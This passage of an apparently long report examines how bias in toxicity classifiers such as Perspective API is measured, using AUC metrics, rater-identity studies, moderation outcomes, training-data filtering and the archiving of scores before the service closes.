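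The effect of a rater's own identity seems to be smaller. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) had three pools of raters in the United States label 25,500 comments from Civil Comments. They had chosen two thirds of the comments because they mentioned African American or LGBTQ people. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and the third was a control pool of people who were neither. Each pool gave every comment five ratings.

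The control pool's odds of giving a more toxic rating were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool, a small but statistically significant difference. The control pool's ratings did not differ significantly from the African American pool's. The largest gap was for threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.71 times those of the African American pool. But the control pool was slightly more likely than the African American pool to label comments as insults.

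Pools of raters can disagree about individual comments even when their ratings differ little on average. On about 12% of comments, the African American or LGBTQ pool's average toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a scale from −2 to 1. Goyal and colleagues found that 71% of these comments mentioned identities, compared with about half of those on which the pools' averages were equal. They take this as support for using raters from the groups that comments mention.

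However, much of the disagreement could be due to chance. If individual ratings of the same comment have a standard deviation of one point, two random sets of five raters from the *same* pool would differ by at least a point on about 11% of comments. A second control pool would have shown how much of the 12% was due to identity.

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) estimated each rater's stable opinion by removing the random part of their answers, then scored classifiers against those opinions instead of the majority vote. On a toxicity task, this lowered AUC from 0.95 to 0.73. A BPSN AUC based on majority labels may therefore overstate how well a classifier matches the judgments of many readers.

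### An example with 20 wrong labels

Random label errors usually make a classifier look worse, but errors that the classifier has learned can make it look better. Suppose a test set has 100 harmless and 40 toxic comments about a group, and raters mislabel 20 of the harmless ones as toxic, perhaps because they contain reclaimed slurs.

The first classifier has learned the same mistake from similar raters. It gives those 20 comments 0.90, the other 80 harmless comments 0.10, and the 40 toxic ones 0.85. The second classifier gives the same scores, except that it correctly gives those 20 comments 0.10. Both give toxic background comments 0.80 and harmless ones 0.20.

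| Classifier | Labels | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the raters' mistake | original | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Repeats the raters' mistake | corrected | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.0 |
| Gets the 20 comments right | original | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Gets the 20 comments right | corrected | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With the original labels, the first classifier's BPSN AUC is 1.0 because the test does not count the 20 comments as harmless. Correcting the labels makes the test count them as harmless, and BPSN AUC falls to 0.80 because they score higher than every toxic background comment. At a threshold of 0.5, the correction also raises the false positive rate in the group from 0% to 20%.

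The second classifier makes no mistakes, but its BNSP AUC is 0.67 under the original labels, which suggests that it misses a lot of abuse against the group. A developer who relied on these labels would choose the worse classifier.

The wrong labels also raise the group's apparent base rate from 29% to 43%. This could make the first classifier's high scores look like accurate predictions about a group that attracts more abuse.

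The labeling errors reported in *Lost in Moderation* seem common enough to matter. The two researchers who read the sample thought that 2% to 13% of each service's false positives were in fact hateful and that 7% to 12% of the missed texts were not. They were unsure about roughly another 10% to 20%. These shares apply only to texts on which a service and the label disagreed. The sample excluded texts that both got wrong, like the 20 comments in the example.

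### Better groups and labels

Borkan and colleagues acknowledged that their test assumes reliable labels, but their two safeguards don't cover these cases. The template sentences don't test dialect or reclaimed slurs, and collecting many ratings per comment reduces random errors but not a misunderstanding that most raters share.

HateCheck has more reliable labels, partly because it leaves out the hardest cases. At least four of the five annotators agreed with the intended label for 99.4% of the cases that Röttger and colleagues first wrote, and the researchers dropped the rest. They had already excluded topics where people disagree about what is hateful, such as humour.

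The formulas don't require groups based on mentions. $D_g^+$ and $D_g^-$ can also be toxic and harmless comments that are written by African Americans, are in AAE, or contain reclaimed slurs, but the data for these groups is hard to get.

Dialect is the easiest to estimate, but it is a poor substitute for an author's race. Among the survey participants whose tweets Sap and colleagues used, estimated dialect had a correlation of only 0.21 with being African American. Asking authors directly is more accurate, but a site would then hold records of its users' race or sexuality, which could harm those users if the records leaked or the site misused them.

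Knowing who wrote a comment isn't enough either. If raters wrongly label harmless AAE comments as toxic, a test on those comments will have the same problem as the example with the 20 wrong labels.

Relabeling can correct this, but Goyal and colleagues needed 382,500 ratings for their 25,500 comments. An outside company recruited the raters and kept their identities from the researchers. To limit how much abuse raters read about their own group, the researchers capped comments scoring above 0.6 on Perspective at 30% of the sample. They also offered a chatroom for support. Raters who belonged to both groups were placed in only one pool, so the study provides little evidence about their particular views.

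Raters from the group that a comment mentions won't always agree with its author. Díaz and colleagues note that some members of the drag community don't take part in mock impoliteness, and that newcomers may mistake it for malice. Expert labels aren't a complete solution either. Goyal and colleagues cite a classifier that was trained on expert labels and flagged tweets as sexist almost twice as often when their language was associated with black people as when it was associated with white people.

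Goyal and colleagues published every rating, so anyone can calculate BPSN AUC for the same comments three times, once with each pool's labels. Only about 2% to 7% of comments were toxic by the pools' average ratings, depending on how much the pools disagreed, so the results would be imprecise, especially for BNSP AUC. If the three values differed by more than chance would explain, a site would have to decide whose judgement of toxicity its classifier should follow.

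## From classifier scores to harm, up to December 2026

A classifier's scores can harm or protect people only when a site acts on them. The site compares a comment's score with a threshold or uses it to place the comment in a queue. It may then remove the comment, hide it or send it to a moderator, which affects the comment's author or its readers. Subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUC depend only on the scores and labels, so they are the same whatever the site does.

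### From a score to an action

If a harmless comment about gay people scores 0.75, a site that removes everything above 0.9 will publish it, and a site that removes everything above 0.7 will delete it. A site that reviews the highest-scoring comments first may publish it early.

A given threshold is also hard to interpret. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective API. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (2026), they note that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set of comments that was half toxic. If 80% of the comments scored 0.8 in such a set are toxic, the odds that one of them is toxic are 4 to 1. On a forum where 8% of comments are toxic, the odds fall to 4 × 0.08/0.92, or about 0.35 to 1, so 26% of comments with that score would be toxic. A site that took 0.8 to mean "80% likely to be toxic" would remove far more harmless comments than it expected.

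The DSA Observatory (2023), which tracks the European Union's rules for online platforms, lists downranking, blocking, shadowbanning and refusing to remove abuse as possible actions besides removal. Shadowbanning means hiding people's posts without telling them, so they have no reason to appeal. Thach, Mayworm and colleagues (2022) write in *(In)visible moderation* that the processes behind removals and suspensions are largely invisible to outsiders, which makes bias in them hard to assess.

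### Rates, counts and people

Suppose a site receives 20,000 harmless comments that mention a group and 900,000 that don't. At the site's threshold, the classifier wrongly flags 4% of the first set (800 comments) and 1% of the second (9,000 comments).

Going by the rates, comments about the group fare four times as badly. Going by the counts, 92% of the wrong flags are on other comments. Neither figure measures the burden on the group's members, who write comments of both kinds, and other people write about the group too. In the table below, members write 45,000 of the 900,000 other comments, and each row makes a different assumption about the rest:

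| Assumption | Wrong flags on members' comments | Share of members' harmless comments flagged | Share of other people's harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members write 2,000 of the comments about the group | 530 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Members write 12,000 of them | 930 | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| As above, but the FPR on members' other comments is 3% because of their dialect | 1,830 | 3.2% | 0.9% |

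All three rows have the same 9,800 wrong flags and FPRs of 4% and 1%. The AUCs could also be identical, because the rows differ only in who wrote the comments. Group members are flagged no more often than other people in the first row, but about 3.5 times as often in the last.

Human review can narrow or widen the gap. Suppose moderators check every flag and uphold 10% of the false alarms on other comments. They then wrongly remove 900 of those comments, or 0.1%. If they uphold 30% of the false alarms on comments about the group, they wrongly remove 240, or 1.2%, and the fourfold gap becomes twelvefold. If they know the group well and uphold only 2.5%, they wrongly remove 20, or 0.1%, and the gap disappears. Successful appeals restore some comments, but only for people who appeal, and a comment restored after a week may have missed the discussion.

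Small differences in error rates can also add up over time. A person who posts 100 harmless comments will get an average of four wrong flags at an FPR of 4% and one at 1%. If the site suspends accounts after three flags and the errors are independent, the chance of a wrongful suspension is 77% at the higher rate and 8% at the lower.

On large platforms, even rare errors affect many people. According to Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021), Facebook reported that its AI models took down 27 million pieces of hate speech in the last three months of 2020, 97% of them before anyone flagged them. If 1% of those removals were wrong, that would be 270,000 wrong removals in one quarter.

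If a higher removal threshold spares 600 harmless comments but lets through 200 more attacks, it is an improvement only if one missed attack does less harm than three wrong removals. That depends on the attacks' content and how many people see them. An AUC counts every comment once, regardless of how many people read it.

### Who loses posts and accounts

The best-known evidence on unequal removals comes from users. Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021), in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, asked 909 people whether a social media site had taken down their content or account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. Overall, 29% had lost content and 12% an account. The results for some groups were:

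| Group | Lost content | Lost an account |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender | 46% | 19% |
| Cisgender | 26% | 10% |
| Conservative | 34% | 21% |
| Politically moderate | 25% | 10% |

16% of Black participants had lost an account, compared with 10% of white participants. The researchers found no statistically significant racial difference in lost content. After they adjusted for age, income, politics and other characteristics, the odds of losing content were about 3.2 times as high for transgender people as for others, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.1 to 5.1.

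In a second survey, 207 transgender, Black or conservative people described posts that sites had removed. Conservatives more often described offensive posts, misinformation or hate speech. Transgender participants described posts about trans or queer issues, and posts removed as "adult" although they seemed to follow the rules. Black participants often described posts about racism or racial justice.

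*Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) interprets the removals of conservatives' content as mostly true positives and reports high levels of false positives for the other two groups. The survey supports this only in part, because Haimson and colleagues had no access to moderation logs, judged posts by users' descriptions of them, and placed some removals in a "gray area" where the rules are unclear.

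The survey also can't show how much of the difference comes from classifiers. Participants thought that the platform itself had removed their content in 68% of cases and that a volunteer moderator or administrator had done so in about 23%. Rules on nudity, which a toxicity classifier doesn't enforce, probably explain some of the "adult" removals. People who post more also have more content that can be removed, and the main questions did not cover how much anyone posted. The TikTok study describes another cause, organised campaigns to report sex workers and LGBTQ people until a platform acts against them. A classifier with perfect AUCs would not prevent those removals.

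Missed attacks are harder to study because sites keep no list of the abuse they overlook. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) instead simulated moderation using data from 16,221 Americans who had rated comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan and said which ones a site should remove. In each run, they drew a team of 20 moderators from these people, let one randomly chosen member decide on each comment, and calculated how much of the toxicity perceived by each group the team had removed.

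With a team that matched the US population, moderation removed 17.5% of the toxicity that women perceived and 14.9% of what men perceived. With a mostly male team, modelled on Reddit's moderators, it removed 12.1% for women and 15.0% for men. Black people had the smallest reduction of any racial group with all four realistic teams, between 10.6% and 13.5%. Lesbian, gay and bisexual people had a smaller reduction than others until they made up about 40% of the team.

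The simulation leaves out platform rules and treats as "toxic" whatever a group's members rated as toxic, regardless of whom the comment was about. The same people supplied both the ratings and the removal decisions, which could exaggerate how well moderators protect their own group. But the results suggest that a site can leave some groups less protected without any error in its software. A classifier trained and tested on such decisions could reproduce this gap in protection and still have a high BNSP AUC for every group.

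Chen and Lee also cite research in which both algorithms and users disproportionately flagged posts about personal experiences of racism. Human review may therefore not correct a classifier's bias.

### Filters on language-model training data

Developers of language models also use toxicity classifiers to remove text from training data. Nobody can appeal these decisions, and the people harmed are those who later use the model.

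In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages, and the same kind of model on three filtered versions. The filters removed every document with a Perspective score above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. These thresholds are very strict, since only about 0.6% of C4 documents score 0.5 or more.

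The researchers measured each model's loss, which is higher when the model predicts a text less well. Filtering generally raised the loss, but it rose more for Wikipedia sentences about actresses than for those about male actors, although the unfiltered model had predicted both almost equally well (losses of 3.414 and 3.412). The loss also rose more for text about ethnic minorities than for text about European Americans, and more for tweets in AAE than for tweets in white-aligned English. Among ethnic groups, it rose most for text about Hispanic Americans, even though the unfiltered model had predicted that text best.

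Welbl and colleagues also found that Perspective scores became a poor measure of toxicity in the filtered models' output. Of the texts from the most strictly filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Human raters checked high-scoring texts from the most heavily detoxified models and found most of them harmless. The most strictly filtered model also appeared more toxic after prompts in AAE, with a 22% chance of producing at least one high-scoring text in 25 attempts, compared with 14% for white-aligned English. Human raters found similar, very low toxicity for both dialects, though in only 100 samples of each.

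Hartmann and colleagues also cite *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) as evidence that such filtering removes minority language from training data. That study did not filter a pretraining corpus. It applied four methods for reducing toxic output to GPT-2, which OpenAI had already trained. All four relied on Civil Comments, and one, PPLM, uses a toxicity classifier to steer the model as it generates text. PPLM raised perplexity, another measure of how badly a model predicts text, by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3 on those that mentioned minorities.

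Crowd workers then compared continuations of 50 tweets in each dialect. All the detoxified models were more likely to change the subject after AAE prompts. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the same skewed data and labels that bias toxicity classifiers. They argue that speakers of AAE may have to switch to another dialect to get good results from a detoxified model.

Later work suggests that the effect depends heavily on the filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to samples of web pages that mentioned about 128,000 people by name. They sorted these people by gender and by whether they came from Western or post-colonial backgrounds. The share of mentions that five of the filters removed was:

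| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, above 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| FastText classifier trained on Jigsaw data | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |

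Perspective removed very little and treated the four groups almost equally. This is consistent with the DeepMind result, because the threshold here was 0.8, compared with 0.2 or less in DeepMind's work, and because a test based on famous people's names doesn't measure how the filter treats dialect or words like "gay". Part of the gap between men and women reflects the content of the pages. Among Western women, the occupation that the toxicity filters and word lists removed most often was pornographic actor.

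Most of the 55 technical reports that Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed don't describe the filtering in enough detail for others to repeat it, so outsiders can't tell how often current models have this problem. To find out whether BPSN AUC predicts the problem, researchers would have to train the same model separately on text kept by two filters that remove equal amounts but have different BPSN AUCs.

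### Silent retraining and circular tests

Of the 241 papers in Hartmann and colleagues' review, 83 test Perspective against other classifiers and 18 criticise it. Of the rest, 61 use it to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion and 29 to filter training data.

Researchers' results from Perspective depend on when they used it, because Jigsaw retrained its models without giving users a version number. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings for testing language models. Perspective scored 21,744 of them above 0.5 in 2020 but 11,676 in February 2023, a fall of 46% (the paper gives 49%). They also rescored the output of 37 language models in HELM, a benchmark then about six months old. The results changed for 13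 models, and one of OpenAI's moved from 35th to 23rd place.

A general fall in scores changes an AUC only if the scores also change order. About 10,000 prompts moved from above 0.5 to below it, while 232 moved the other way. Each of the 232 had scored lower than each of the 10,000 and now scored higher, so more than two million pairs changed order. A BPSN AUC from 2020 may therefore be a poor guide to the classifier that sites were using in 2023.

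Hartmann and colleagues also describe circular evaluation, in which developers use Perspective both to develop a language model and to evaluate it. Suppose Perspective gives harmless sentences about gay people toxicity scores that are too high. A developer who filters training data with it removes many of these sentences, and the resulting model writes fewer of them. The model then gets a better toxicity score from Perspective, even though it has only become less able to discuss gay people.

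A bias test is circular if its labels come from the classifier being tested. If researchers label comments toxic when Perspective scores them above 0.5 and non-toxic otherwise, every comment labeled toxic scores higher than every comment labeled non-toxic. Perspective's Subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUC are then all exactly 1.0 for every group, however biased Perspective is. Human labels avoid this, but they can contain the same mistakes as the classifier if the raters are similar to those who labeled its training data.

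Third, outside researchers could measure disparities in Perspective's scores but not explain them. For example, one study in the review found that an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Jigsaw did not document who its annotators were or fully describe the data, so outsiders can't tell whether a disparity comes from the annotators, their instructions or the comments they saw. Jigsaw's researchers could explain the high scores for "gay" only because they had the training data.

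Hartmann and colleagues warn against concluding that Perspective was worse than its competitors. Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published datasets, model descriptions and its own tests for bias, while other companies disclosed much less.

### What the closure ends and what the archive keeps

Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access to Perspective in February 2026 and offers no help with moving to another service. After Perspective closes on 31 December, nobody outside the company will be able to score new sentences with it, so researchers won't be able to check a suspicious result by swapping "gay" for "straight" in a comment, or run new templates for a group that earlier tests left out. Older versions were already unavailable, leaving only the scores that researchers had saved.

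Between 22 May and 28 August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues collected Perspective's scores for 5,897,618 texts from 77 datasets, and they have archived the scores. The archive has six scores for each text, including toxicity and identity attack. It gives record numbers instead of the texts, so users have to match the scores to the original datasets, some of which may have lost posts since.

The archive includes Civil Comments, Dixon and colleagues' template sentences, HateXplain and HateCheck, so anyone can calculate the three AUCs for the 2026 version on the same comments that Borkan and colleagues used in 2019. Higher AUCs would be only weak evidence of less bias, though, because Jigsaw may have trained later versions on Civil Comments.

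Researchers can also change the groups and labels, since neither affects the scores. Goyal and colleagues took their comments from Civil Comments, so most of them should have archived scores. Researchers can therefore still test Perspective against the labels from each of the three pools after the closure.

Two technical details limit such tests. The archive records when Perspective scored each text but not which version was used, so an unannounced update during the summer could make two datasets incomparable. According to a study that Hartmann and colleagues cite, Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so a longer comment that becomes abusive near the end may score low because the abuse came after the cut-off, not because Perspective failed to recognise it.

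The available replacements have some of the same problems. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's labels. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the model name that users request. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no existing classifier has both fixed versions and a clear statement of what it measures.

### Which claims about harm an AUC supports

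Harm is what social scientists call a construct, something they can't observe directly and have to infer from what they can measure. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply this idea to computer systems. They ask whether a measure is reliable (gives stable results when repeated) and valid (captures the construct). *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) lists their seven components of validity, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) defines several of them.

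As a measure of harm to a group's members, BPSN AUC does poorly on most of these components:

- Face validity, or plausibility: it is plausible as a warning sign, since harmless comments with high scores are at risk of removal.
- Content validity, or coverage of everything relevant: it leaves out missed attacks on the group, bias against dialects and everything that happens after scoring.
- Discriminant validity, or freedom from other influences: it can also be low because a group attracts more abuse, even if the scores are accurate, or because the classifier misses toxic background comments.
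- Convergent and predictive validity, or agreement with other measures and with later outcomes: these are unknown, because neither Haimson and colleagues nor Chen and Lee tested a classifier's AUC.
- Hypothesis validity, or support for what researchers already know: this is its strongest point, because in 2019 it was low for the words that had prompted users' complaints.
- Consequential validity, or the effects of using the measure: developers who choose models by BPSN AUC may prefer one like Surana's reweighted model, which gave more harmless comments extremely high scores.

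Its reliability is good if researchers keep the classifier and the comments fixed and the group is large. Silent retraining breaks the first condition.

BPSN AUC is much more valid as a measure of something narrower, namely how often harmless comments about a group outscore toxic comments about other things. The difficulty comes when researchers use it to support a broader claim. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, found this kind of mismatch in their survey of 146 papers on bias in language technology. The papers' motivations were often vague, and their measures fitted those motivations poorly. Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to state which system behaviours are harmful, in what ways, to whom and why. BPSN AUC describes a behaviour, but the other three answers need different evidence:

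| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Harmless comments about gay people often outscore toxic comments about other things | BPSN AUC with a confidence interval, on reliably labelled comments |
| The word "gay" causes the high scores | Scores for sentences that differ only in that word |
| A site wrongly flags harmless comments about gay people more often than others | FPRs at the site's threshold, on its own comments |
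| The site wrongly removes more of what gay people write | Authors' identities, the number of comments they write, and decisions after review and appeal |
| The site protects gay people less from abuse | Attacks that it missed, how many people saw them, and gay readers' own judgements |
| Wrong removals drive gay people away | Activity before and after removals, compared with that of similar users |
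| A training-data filter makes a language model worse for gay people | Models trained with and without the filter, and ratings from gay users |

Researchers can test the first two claims with public data and access to a classifier. To test the claims about a particular site, they need that site's thresholds and moderation records, which Haimson and colleagues could not get.
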